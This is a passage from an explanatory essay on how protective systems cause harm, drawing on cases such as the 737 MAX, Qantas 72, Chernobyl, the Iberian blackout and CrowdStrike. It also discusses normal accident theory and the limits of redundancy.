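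If the danger is half as common, the same system does more harm than good, because its expected benefit falls to 0.0045 while its expected harm stays at about 0.005. As with the sprinkler over the servers, only the context has changed. The system breaks even when the danger arises in about 1 in 18,000 uses.

A design change can make the system helpful again in the safer setting. Suppose the makers set a stricter activation threshold, which halves the false activations but also lowers *r* from 0.9 to 0.7. The benefit in that setting is then 0.0035 and the harm 0.0025, though the same threshold may not suit other settings.

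Thomas is sceptical of attaching probabilities to software errors because engineers should fix any error they know about, and if they don't know about an error, any probability between 0% and 100% only expresses their ignorance. This is a good argument against using an estimated error rate to justify leaving a known flaw in place. But people deciding whether to install a system can't wait until they know everything about it, and they can often measure *q* by counting false activations in service. Rare dangers are a bigger problem because people may not know *p* to within a factor of two, and in this example that difference determines whether the system is worth having.

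The formula also leaves out the cost of buying and maintaining the system, and faults that disable several protections at once. It assumes that a system never makes matters worse when it acts in real danger, which is false for doors that open on a burning train while it is moving. It adds up harms to different people, although emergency braking may save a pedestrian in one case and injure the driver behind in another.

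Above all, the formula treats people's behaviour as fixed. People who feel protected may take more risks, which raises *p*, and alarm fatigue may lower *r*. The size of the change matters. Without the system, the expected harm in the first example is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 per use. If people get into danger more often once they have the system, so that *p* rises to *p*′, the expected harm with it is

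*p*′ × (1 − *r*) × *H* + (1 − *p*′) × *q* × *h*.

With *r* = 0.9, this reaches 0.01 only if people get into danger about five times as often as before. If the system averts only 60% of dangers, an increase of about a quarter is enough. Changes in behaviour are therefore most likely to cancel out the benefit of a protection when the protection is weak.

### A device that people count on

The hardest case to classify is a device that fails to act after people have come to rely on it. For example, a car has a light that warns of vehicles in the driver's blind spot, and after a year with it, the driver has stopped looking over her shoulder. One day mud covers the sensor, the light stays off, and she pulls out into a motorcycle.

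Whether removing the light prevents the harm depends on how we remove it. If somebody had disconnected it that morning without telling her, the crash would still have happened, which suggests failure by absence. If the car had never had the light, she would probably have looked, which suggests failure by presence. For someone deciding whether to fit such lights, the relevant comparison is with a car that never had one, because its drivers know they have to look. But a working light would also have prevented the crash, so both definitions apply.

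Both kinds of failure matter because they suggest different remedies. Someone who sees only a failure by absence will ask for a better sensor, which would reduce missed warnings but might make drivers rely on the light even more. Someone who also sees a failure by presence might add a signal that shows when the sensor is blocked. ISO mentions a similar problem, "mode confusion", in which a driver thinks a function is on when it is off. Experts can make this kind of mistake too. Leveson and Thomas report that pilots in Moscow in 2012 increased engine power because they believed reverse thrust would slow their aircraft.

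In STPA, the blind-spot crash would produce two entries, one for the light that did not come on and one for the driver who did not look. In explaining why the driver did not look, the analyst would find the driver's assumption that a dark light means an empty lane.

We can't easily establish what would have happened in a car without the light. The driver might have been careless anyway, and only a comparison of many drivers with and without the light could show how much difference it makes. Before calling a single accident of this kind a failure by presence, an investigator should look for evidence that somebody gave up a precaution because of the device, such as a change in habits or written instructions to rely on it. Otherwise, almost any failure by absence could be classified as a failure by presence, since people usually place some trust in the protection they have.

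## Protective actions that cause the harm

A protective system can do harm directly by pushing, stopping or disconnecting something at the wrong moment, whereas a blind-spot light that fails to come on does harm only because the driver has come to trust it. STPA classes the harmful action as a command provided in a context where it is unsafe. Engineers also need to know why the command was wrong, because the remedy for a false reading is better information, while the remedy for a rigid rule is a different rule or someone with the power to set it aside.

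Investigators have examined several accidents of this kind in detail. Because people study these cases for their bad outcomes, they show how protective actions cause harm but not how often.

### A false reading on the 737 MAX

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them in a new position, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could lower the nose without a command from the pilots.

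MCAS could activate on a high reading from only one angle-of-attack sensor. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that reading was false, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to climb. Good Morning America reports that the pilot manual did not mention MCAS and that many alarms were sounding in both cockpits. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

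The US House committee that investigated the crashes blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). One of these assumptions, according to Business Jet Traveler, was that pilots who barely knew of the system could overcome any malfunction. Boeing had reason to doubt this, because one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in 2012 and concluded that the result could be catastrophic (Fortune, 2020).

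Neither aircraft was close to a stall. Without MCAS, the pilots would still have had a broken sensor and misleading warnings, but nothing would have kept forcing the nose down. On these two flights, the harm clearly came from the system's presence.

Boeing had also used MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46. According to Kroll and colleagues, the company told regulators that the system's success there was sufficient evidence for the MAX. This argument holds only if the tanker had flown enough to reveal a rare fault and the system was essentially the same on both aircraft.

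Both premises were weak. The US Air Force received its first KC-46 in January 2019, nearly two years after the FAA certified the MAX, so Boeing can't have had a long service record to cite. Even a long record would have been limited evidence of safety, because after *N* flight hours without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* (at 95% confidence). A million trouble-free hours would rule out only rates above roughly one failure in 330,000 hours, and even that rate is far too high for a fault that can destroy an airliner.

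The second premise was false. The tanker's version compared two sensors and had less power to move the nose. Kroll and colleagues also note that Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences in the MAX. The tanker's record was evidence about a different design, flown by military crews in a different setting.

### Whether MCAS was a safety system

Fortune describes MCAS as a way to make the MAX feel the same to pilots as previous 737s, while Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) describes it as a way to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. Both can be true, because the pitching changed how the controls felt to pilots.

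MCAS supports the claim that safety systems can do harm only if Boeing added it at least partly to keep pilots away from a stall. If Boeing added it only so that airlines could move their pilots to the MAX without expensive new training, it was a commercial feature, and the crashes are evidence about automation in general. As with the hospitals' cost label, both purposes were probably present. Certification rules on how an aircraft handles near a stall exist for safety reasons, which is enough to make MCAS a safety system. But it is a borderline case, so an argument about safety systems shouldn't rest mainly on it.

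### Three sensors on an Airbus

Qantas flight 72 is a clearer case. The Airbus A330's flight computers include functions that lower the nose when the angle of attack gets dangerously high, and nobody disputes that these functions are meant to protect the aircraft. The computers also compared three separate sources of data, whereas MCAS relied on one.

On 7 October 2008 the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the three units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes what followed in *In-flight upset* (2011). The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of mostly false warnings. Two minutes after the first spikes, the computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers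 and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed within three minutes.

The computers normally averaged the first two of three angle-of-attack values. If either differed sharply from the other two, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This method could handle a single spike, but not several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus had put the design through peer review, a safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s, and none of them revealed the problem.

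The ATSB attributed the accident to this design limitation combined with a rare fault in the data unit. Without the protective functions, the aircraft would have flown on level with incorrect instrument readings, and no one would have been injured by a sudden dive. The dive did more harm because at least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts undone. People without belts were hurt far more often and more badly.

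The flaw had caused only one such dive in over 28 million flight hours, and the ATSB found that this was within the range that certification rules accept for an event of this severity, about one in 10 million hours. The true rate is uncertain, because a single event in that many hours is statistically compatible with anything from about one dive in a billion hours to one in 5 million. The dives were very rare even at the highest of these rates. A fair judgement of the protection would also count the stalls it prevented, but there is no comparable figure for those.

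### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

On Qantas flight 72 the computers had the wrong information. At Chernobyl an operator gave the command to shut down the reactor, which is normally right, but the reactor was in a state that made shutting it down dangerous.

*Control rods* absorb neutrons, so pushing them into a reactor slows the chain reaction. An emergency shutdown, or *scram*, sends them all in. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains why the first moments of a scram could have the opposite effect in this type of reactor:

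1. Most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so it kept water out of the space that a withdrawn rod left behind and made the rod more effective.
2. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it.
3. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel.
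4. The bottom of the core therefore lost some of its absorber before the absorbing part of the rod arrived, and the reaction there sped up.

The size of this "positive scram" effect depended on how the reactor was running. On 26 April 1986, during a low-power test, the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods, so the graphite could push water out of many channels at once.

According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the button at 01:23:40 on the foreman's instructions. Three seconds later, alarms showed power rising too fast. The log entry for 01:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

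In 1986, Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident on an unlikely series of rule violations by the staff, and the IAEA's advisers found this plausible. In their 1992 update, the advisers listed the design of the control rods and their slow insertion among the features with "a primary influence" on the accident.

Experts have disagreed about what started the surge, so it is less certain what would have happened without the button. One view is that water began boiling at the bottom of the core as the pumps slowed down, and in this design boiling speeds up the reaction. In that case, the reactor may already have been beyond rescue, and the shutdown failed by absence because the rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully and the operators did not have that long. The other view is that the rods started the surge, which would make it a failure by presence. The two effects could also have combined.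 The rod design was dangerous whichever view is right, but the popular claim that Chernobyl's own safety button blew up the reactor is more definite than the evidence supports.

The staff had a rule that could have kept them out of this state. They had to shut the reactor down if the *reactivity margin*, a measure of the absorbing power still in reserve in the core, fell below the equivalent of 15 rods. But according to an operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, staff thought the rule was about spreading power evenly through the core. They did not know that a low margin could make the shutdown itself dangerous. The instrument that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The rule also required a shutdown in the very condition where the first seconds of a shutdown were most hazardous.

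### A robotaxi that pulled over

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, programmed its robotaxis to pull over after some collisions so that they would not block traffic or expose passengers to a second crash.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over. It dragged her about six metres, at up to 11 kilometres an hour, before stopping again.

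In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its robotaxis to change the software. In its recall notice to the US road safety regulator, Cruise acknowledged that the car should have stayed where it was. Without the pull-over function, the woman would still have been hit twice and trapped, so only the injuries from the dragging count as failure by presence.

This accident resembles the Airbus case as well as Chernobyl, because the software represented the collision incorrectly. Better information about the impact was one possible solution, but unlike in the Airbus case, there was another. Cruise could have required the car to stay put unless it had established that nobody was underneath, just as the Soviet designers could have built rods that were safe to insert from any position.

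### Power plants that disconnected in turn

A safeguard can also respond correctly to local conditions and still damage the larger system. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. About 55 million people lost power, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026). A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated. Their briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

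*Overvoltage protection* disconnects a power plant, or the transformer that links it to the grid, before high voltage damages the equipment. To see how this can endanger a grid, it helps to know about *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and electrical equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output:

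*Q* = *P* × tan(arccos *pf*),

where *P* is the plant's output, *Q* the reactive power it absorbs and *pf* a constant called the power factor. For a power factor of 0.98, *Q* is about a fifth of *P*. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that when large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in the last minutes, the grid lost roughly 100 units of absorption (megavars). A plant that disconnects takes all its absorption with it. The voltage then rises for its neighbours, and their protection may disconnect them too.

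The trouble began with another protective action. In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid started swinging back and forth. Operators reconnected idle lines and reduced exports to France, which damped the swings but raised the voltage. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected plants that were supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars. Nineteen seconds later, plants supplying 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, followed within about a second by another 928 megawatts across several provinces. Voltage then rose steeply, and the two countries' grids fell out of sync with the rest of Europe's.

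A disconnection was correct if the voltage at the equipment exceeded the permitted threshold for the required time. It was premature if the owner had set the threshold too low or had left out the delay that lets a brief spike pass. Bialek points out that Spanish plants should stay connected up to 435 kilovolts on the main grid, and that the voltage there was below this limit during all three groups of disconnections, with 417.9 kilovolts near Granada.

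Some of these disconnections may not have been premature, because the protection often measures voltage inside the plant's own network, where it can be higher than on the grid. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the American research institute EPRI, describes this happening. The expert panel found that many settings "diverged from applicable requirements or were not aligned with system needs", which covers both owners who broke the rules and owners who followed unsuitable ones. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains how a plant could obey the rules and still disconnect at the top of the grid's permitted range. The Spanish grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts for short periods, and some plants were required to stay connected only up to that voltage. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the last group disconnected, so it is unknown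 what share of the 2,010 megawatts disconnected prematurely.

Missing voltage control was a separate problem. Spanish renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have but faced no financial penalty. *Shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, had to be switched on by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. In Portugal, larger renewable plants do help to control voltage, and no plants disconnected until the Spanish voltage was out of control. Their voltage control may have helped, though Portugal also keeps its grid to a lower maximum voltage.

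Each party favours the explanation that suits it. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, called for a review of protection settings to prevent more "incorrect disconnections". Energy Institute reports that the electricity companies' association replied that Red Eléctrica had not arranged enough voltage control. Two of those companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for a review by EPRI, which treats disconnections at high voltage as symptoms of poor voltage control. The expert panel's findings support both sides in part, and the panel declined to assign liability. Spain's competition authority opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies in April 2026, and Bialek knew of no results by August.

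The useful comparison is with overvoltage protection that waits as long as the equipment can safely bear before disconnecting a plant, rather than with no protection at all, because a grid without it would sooner or later wreck its own equipment. Settings with that longer delay would have slowed the cascade and might have stopped it. With enough voltage control, the poor settings would probably have gone unnoticed that day. The owners' incentives made the problem worse, because a plant that stays connected too long risks its owner's equipment, while a blackout harms everyone.

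As the frequency fell, the grids automatically cut off some customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. This is the right response to a shortage of power, but it also removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Bialek reports that blocking the disconnections would not have prevented the blackout, so this defence was not a failure by presence.

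### A block that doctors could barely override

In the cases so far, the protection relied on false information, acted in an unsuitable state, or served only part of the system. A protection with none of these problems can still do harm if nobody can easily make an exception.

Warfarin prevents blood clots. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens its effect, so a patient who takes both may bleed dangerously. Ordering software can warn doctors about the combination, but *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (AHRQ PSNet, 2016) notes that they ignore many such warnings, especially those that seem clinically unimportant. Strom and colleagues (2010) therefore tested a nearly absolute block, which a doctor who wanted the second drug could not simply click away.

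In a trial that began in August 2006, researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the block or to standard practice. Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes of the alert.

| | Nearly absolute block | Standard practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Doctor did not reorder the drug | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients with delayed treatment reported as a consequence | 4 | None reported |

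Doctors were much less likely to reorder the drug with the block (adjusted odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). But four patients got urgently needed drugs late, two of them warfarin and two the antibiotic. The university's review board stopped the trial after about six months. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, says the delays harmed nobody, but Strom said the block "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*. The two statements are compatible only if Strom counts the delay itself as a harm and Penn Medicine does not.

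With standard practice, these four patients would presumably have received their drugs sooner, so the delays are a failure by presence. It is much less clear whether the block did more harm than good overall. If doctors had responded to the 194 alerts as the other group did, they would have held back about 26 times, so the block stopped roughly 85 further orders, or 21 for every delay. But most patients who take both drugs don't have a serious bleed. If 2% did (a figure chosen only for illustration), the 85 orders would have led to one or two bleeds, compared with four delays of uncertain seriousness.

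The trial wasn't designed to settle this, since it measured what doctors ordered, not what happened to patients. With only four delays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5% of alerts. The board's decision was understandable, because it was weighing four known patients against only an estimate. The trial is still better evidence than any of the accidents, since it had a comparison group and counted the protection's successes as well as its failures.

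### Remedies and the risks they bring

After the MAX crashes, the FAA required MCAS to receive data from two sensors. Suppose that each sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other. A system that relies on one sensor will then activate falsely on one flight in 100,000, and a system that needs both to agree will do so on one in 10 billion. But a disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so the two-sensor system has to switch itself off, which will happen on about two flights in 100,000. The change therefore replaces a rare false activation with a slightly less rare loss of the function. This is a good exchange for MCAS, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, but it would be a bad one for a function that the aircraft can't fly without. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but the software that compares the sensors can have flaws of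 its own, as it did on Qantas flight 72.

Engineers can also limit what a protection can do. Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and never so strongly that the pilots can't counter it by pulling back on the controls. A limited system does less damage when it is wrong, but may be too weak when the danger is real. Restraint also carries risks in the other cases. A robotaxi that stays still after a crash won't drag anybody, but it may block an ambulance or leave its passengers in fast traffic. Plants that stay connected longer support the grid at some risk to their own equipment. The European investigators therefore want grid operators to check thresholds and minimum delays against what the equipment can withstand, according to Enlit.

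The third remedy is to let a person override the protection. If this is easy, people may do it too often. In the Philadelphia trial, doctors under standard practice went ahead after 86.5% of alerts. Some will have had good reasons, but it's unlikely that nearly all did. An override also depends on somebody understanding in time what is happening. The MAX had switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail, but the Lion Air pilots had never heard of the system they needed to stop. In Spain, people controlled the shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but only 27 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the failure of the last link to France.

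## Added complexity and shared weak points

The second sensor on the 737 MAX makes a false activation of MCAS 100,000 times less likely only if the two sensors fail independently. If one bad batch of parts or one careless repair can affect both, the improvement is smaller. Duplicating parts in this way, which engineers call *redundancy*, usually helps, but some researchers think that in certain systems each added protection also causes new accidents.

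### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. His encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the premise that any part of a system can fail, including its procedures and staff. People therefore add backups and alarms. But occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that no designer foresaw, get past the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the failures also spread quickly, they can bring down the whole system. Perrow calls this a *system accident* and thinks that some systems will eventually have one, however hard people try to prevent it. He calls such accidents "normal" because they result from the kind of system involved, not because they happen often.

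Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that are hard to see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is more complex in this sense than an assembly line. *Tight coupling* means that trouble in one part quickly reaches others, with little slack to absorb it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. It can fail suddenly, but engineers understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. Nuclear plants have both properties.

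Added protection can increase both complexity and tight coupling. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the fire alarm added complexity by connecting an office sprinkler to an otherwise unrelated data centre, and it added tight coupling by cutting the power immediately. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island that the operators could easily have handled one at a time. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, the operators made matters worse by following their training, and over half the core melted.

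Some protections have the opposite effect. Perrow notes that rules for keeping aircraft apart made air traffic control less tightly coupled. For systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, he recommends simplifying them and loosening their coupling in this way, cutting them back sharply, or giving them up.

### A loose plate at Fermi 1

In the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, liquid sodium coolant flowed upwards through the core. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, explains that late in the design somebody raised the concern that if the core melted, the fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The builders therefore added cone-shaped guides to spread molten fuel out and covered them with thin plates of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

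Two of the six plates came loose, and the sodium carried them up towards the core. On 5 October 1966 two fuel assemblies overheated and partly melted. Lochbaum's *Meltdown Proof* (2013) describes later calculations and experiments, which indicated that the plates had blocked about 97% of the coolant flow through these assemblies. According to NRC's *Fermi*, a summary by the US nuclear regulator, there was no abnormal release to the environment, and the reactor restarted three years and nine months later. By then workers had removed the guides, having decided they served no useful safety purpose.

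This is a clear failure by presence, because a part meant to limit a meltdown caused one. But it is a poor example of a system accident. Only one kind of part came loose, and Lochbaum points out that the designers could have asked what would happen if it did. The trouble also developed slowly for a supposedly tightly coupled system, which gave workers months to investigate. Sodium leaving some assemblies was 20% to 25% hotter than expected in June and 40% to 47% hotter in August, but workers thought the thermometers might be faulty.

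### What two protections share

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. Sagan, a political scientist, gives three ways in which redundancy can backfire:

- **Common-cause failure.** One fault or event disables several protections at once. For example, a guard who works for the terrorists may defeat the whole force.
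- **Shirking.** People do less because they expect others to do the job.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected do more dangerous things.

The importance of common causes is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that each of two protections fails one time in 1,000. If they fail independently, they fail together one time in a million. Now suppose that a share *β* of each protection's failures comes from a cause that disables both. If *p* is the probability that one protection fails,

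probability that both fail = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 5%, both protections fail together about one time in 20,000. That is about 50 times as often as if their failures were independent, but still 20 times less often than one protection fails alone. Adding a third protection exposed to the same cause would leave the rate at about one in 20,000. Halving the shared causes would reduce the rate for two protections to about one in 38,500.

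*β* is hard to measure. *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* (Watson and Edwards, 1979) reported general difficulty in assessing common-mode failures. In the example, the two protections fail together so rarely that engineers could test them thousands of times and still believe they were independent.

Sometimes the shared cause is location. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, recalls a DC-10 airliner whose backup hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage, so a single accident destroyed them all. Weather can also be the shared cause. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber rings sealing a rocket joint, one as a backup. On the unusually cold morning of its launch in January 1986, both had lost the flexibility they needed to seal.

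In these cases the backup did little good, but it did not cause the failure. A second protection makes things directly worse only if it can damage the first. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of an aircraft that can fly on any one of its engines. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures, such as explosions and fires, also destroy the other engines. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000 (a figure chosen here for illustration), the aircraft crashes on about 10 flights in 10,000 with one engine, 8 with two and 12 with three.

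The 40% is an assumption, but a third engine would reduce safety even if the share were much smaller. Two engines rarely fail independently on the same flight, so a third adds little protection. At this failure rate, adding it makes the aircraft less safe if more than about one engine failure in 1,000 destroys the other engines. Sagan says that Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

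### Would more guards help?

Unlike redundant engines, guards may shirk when they know that others are also on duty. Norman suspects that reviewers shirked in a similar way before the 2004 crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently happened because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews. This is weak evidence of shirking, because the reviewers may all have relied on the same drawings, which would make the failure a common-cause error rather than a result of laziness.

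*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) presents a computer simulation of Sagan's argument. In it, a site has eight guards and needs ten, and managers hire more whenever security seems too low. Infiltration did make hiring backfire, mainly because supervisors could properly control only ten guards. Security rose at first, then fell before reaching its target. With 12 guards, the assumed chance of infiltration was 20 times as high.

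Shirking alone wasted money but did not make the site less secure. At the effort levels Ghaffarzadegan assumed, about 17 guards do the work of 10 attentive ones. Shirking did make infiltration worse, because managers hired more people to compensate. Overcompensation alone did not backfire either, although managers who felt secure opened more risky facilities until little spare protection remained. The simulation therefore supports Sagan on common causes and, with qualifications, on shirking, but less so on overcompensation. When managers expanded supervision along with the guard force, security stayed close to its target.

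The simulation tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, not whether real guards behave this way. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that extra guards can also make each guard more effective. Some American guards said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay and fight if there were more of them. A larger force also makes it possible to require two people to be present for critical tasks. One traitor is a serious problem when five guards face three attackers, but may matter little when there are 20 guards.

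Bunn also shows how much depends on the assumed strength of shirking. In Sagan's version, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, the chances of stopping it are:

| Number of guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
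|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% |

The first version implies that a site with ten guards is defenceless, which is hard to believe. Bunn knows of no public data that would show which curve is right, but suggests collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. Until someone does, Sagan's argument gives sites good reason to check how a larger force performs, but little reason to keep the force small.

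### Two orders for one aircraft

Protections can also interfere with each other when each works as designed. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, equipment that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, gives the sequence:

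| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS's advice |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

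In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Either TCAS or the controller's order alone would probably have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had lacked TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the controller had said nothing, the Tupolev's crew would presumably have climbed. The collision therefore meets the test for failure by presence, although only the combination of the equipment and the order was dangerous.

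Pilots lacked a clear rule about which order to follow. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as explaining that the only procedure TCAS allows is to obey it, even if that means departing from a controller's instructions. But the investigators found the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes a near-collision over Japan that had given warning of the problem 17 months earlier. A trainee controller contradicted TCAS, and two airliners carrying 677 people missed each other by 35 feet.

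A rule that gives TCAS priority costs little and adds no equipment. This is some evidence against Perrow's pessimism, because people had seen this interaction before and could have prevented it without a redesign.

### An update that every check approved

To stop attacks, security software needs extensive access to a computer. CrowdStrike's Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early to catch malicious programs that also start early. An error in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

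On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon software crashed Windows computers in many organisations. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a detection feature whose definition listed 21 inputs, while the software on the computers supplied only 20. The mismatch had done no harm since February because every earlier update accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never read it. The July update checked for a particular value there, which made the software read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

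CrowdStrike had several checks that could have caught the error, but they shared a weak point. The 12 automated test cases all accepted any value in the 21st field. The program that validated updates was written on the mistaken assumption that the software on the computers supplied all 21 inputs, so it approved the July update. More tests of the same kind would also have missed the error, but a single test with a specific value in each field would have revealed it.

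The damage was much worse because CrowdStrike sent such updates to its customers without trying them on a small group first, so one error could reach them almost at once. It now releases the updates in stages and gives customers more control over when they arrive. The updates exist to respond quickly to new attacks, so customers in the later stages wait longer for protection. The company also added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list, which doesn't delay the updates. By 29 July about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

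Without Falcon, these computers would not have crashed that day, so this was a failure by presence. Customers may still be better off with Falcon, because it also prevents attacks, which are harder to see than the crash.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers drew a more hopeful lesson from high-reliability organisations, such as US air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists features these organisations supposedly share, including leaders who put safety first, constant training, learning from near misses, redundancy, and giving the people closest to a danger the authority to act on it.

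High-reliability researchers use this last feature to answer one of Perrow's main arguments. He thought that tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion, while complexity requires local judgement, because only people on the spot can understand what is going wrong. He concluded that an organisation can hardly have both. The researchers reply that it can, if everyone shares the same goals and training and local staff make the decisions.

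Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides. They argue that the model organisations are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. American controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and leave plenty of space between aircraft, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. If so, their good records fit Perrow's theory and provide little evidence about nuclear plants. Safety is also nearly the whole purpose of air traffic control, whereas most companies must weigh it against other goals.

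They object that Perrow considers redundancy the only way to make a system safer, when engineers can often remove a hazard altogether or simplify the design. This is a good point about engineering but a little unfair to Perrow, who himself recommends simpler and more loosely coupled designs.

People also have to keep up good habits. For years, the company responsible for Zurich's airspace had tolerated one controller resting on quiet nights while the other worked alone. A second controller was still on the staff list, but nobody was at the second workstation when the Tupolev and the Boeing approached each other.

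### Whether the theory could be wrong

Normal accident theory is difficult to refute. If a complex, tightly coupled system runs for decades without a disaster, a supporter can say that its accident hasn't happened yet. This is right in the sense that, if the chance of an accident is *p* a year, the chance of at least one in *N* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches certainty as *N* grows for any *p* above zero. But with *p* at one in 10,000, a single reactor running for 40 years has only a 0.4% chance of an accident, while 400 such reactors have about an 80% chance of at least one. Perrow gives neither an accident rate nor a number of systems, and without them the claim that accidents are inevitable is not very informative.

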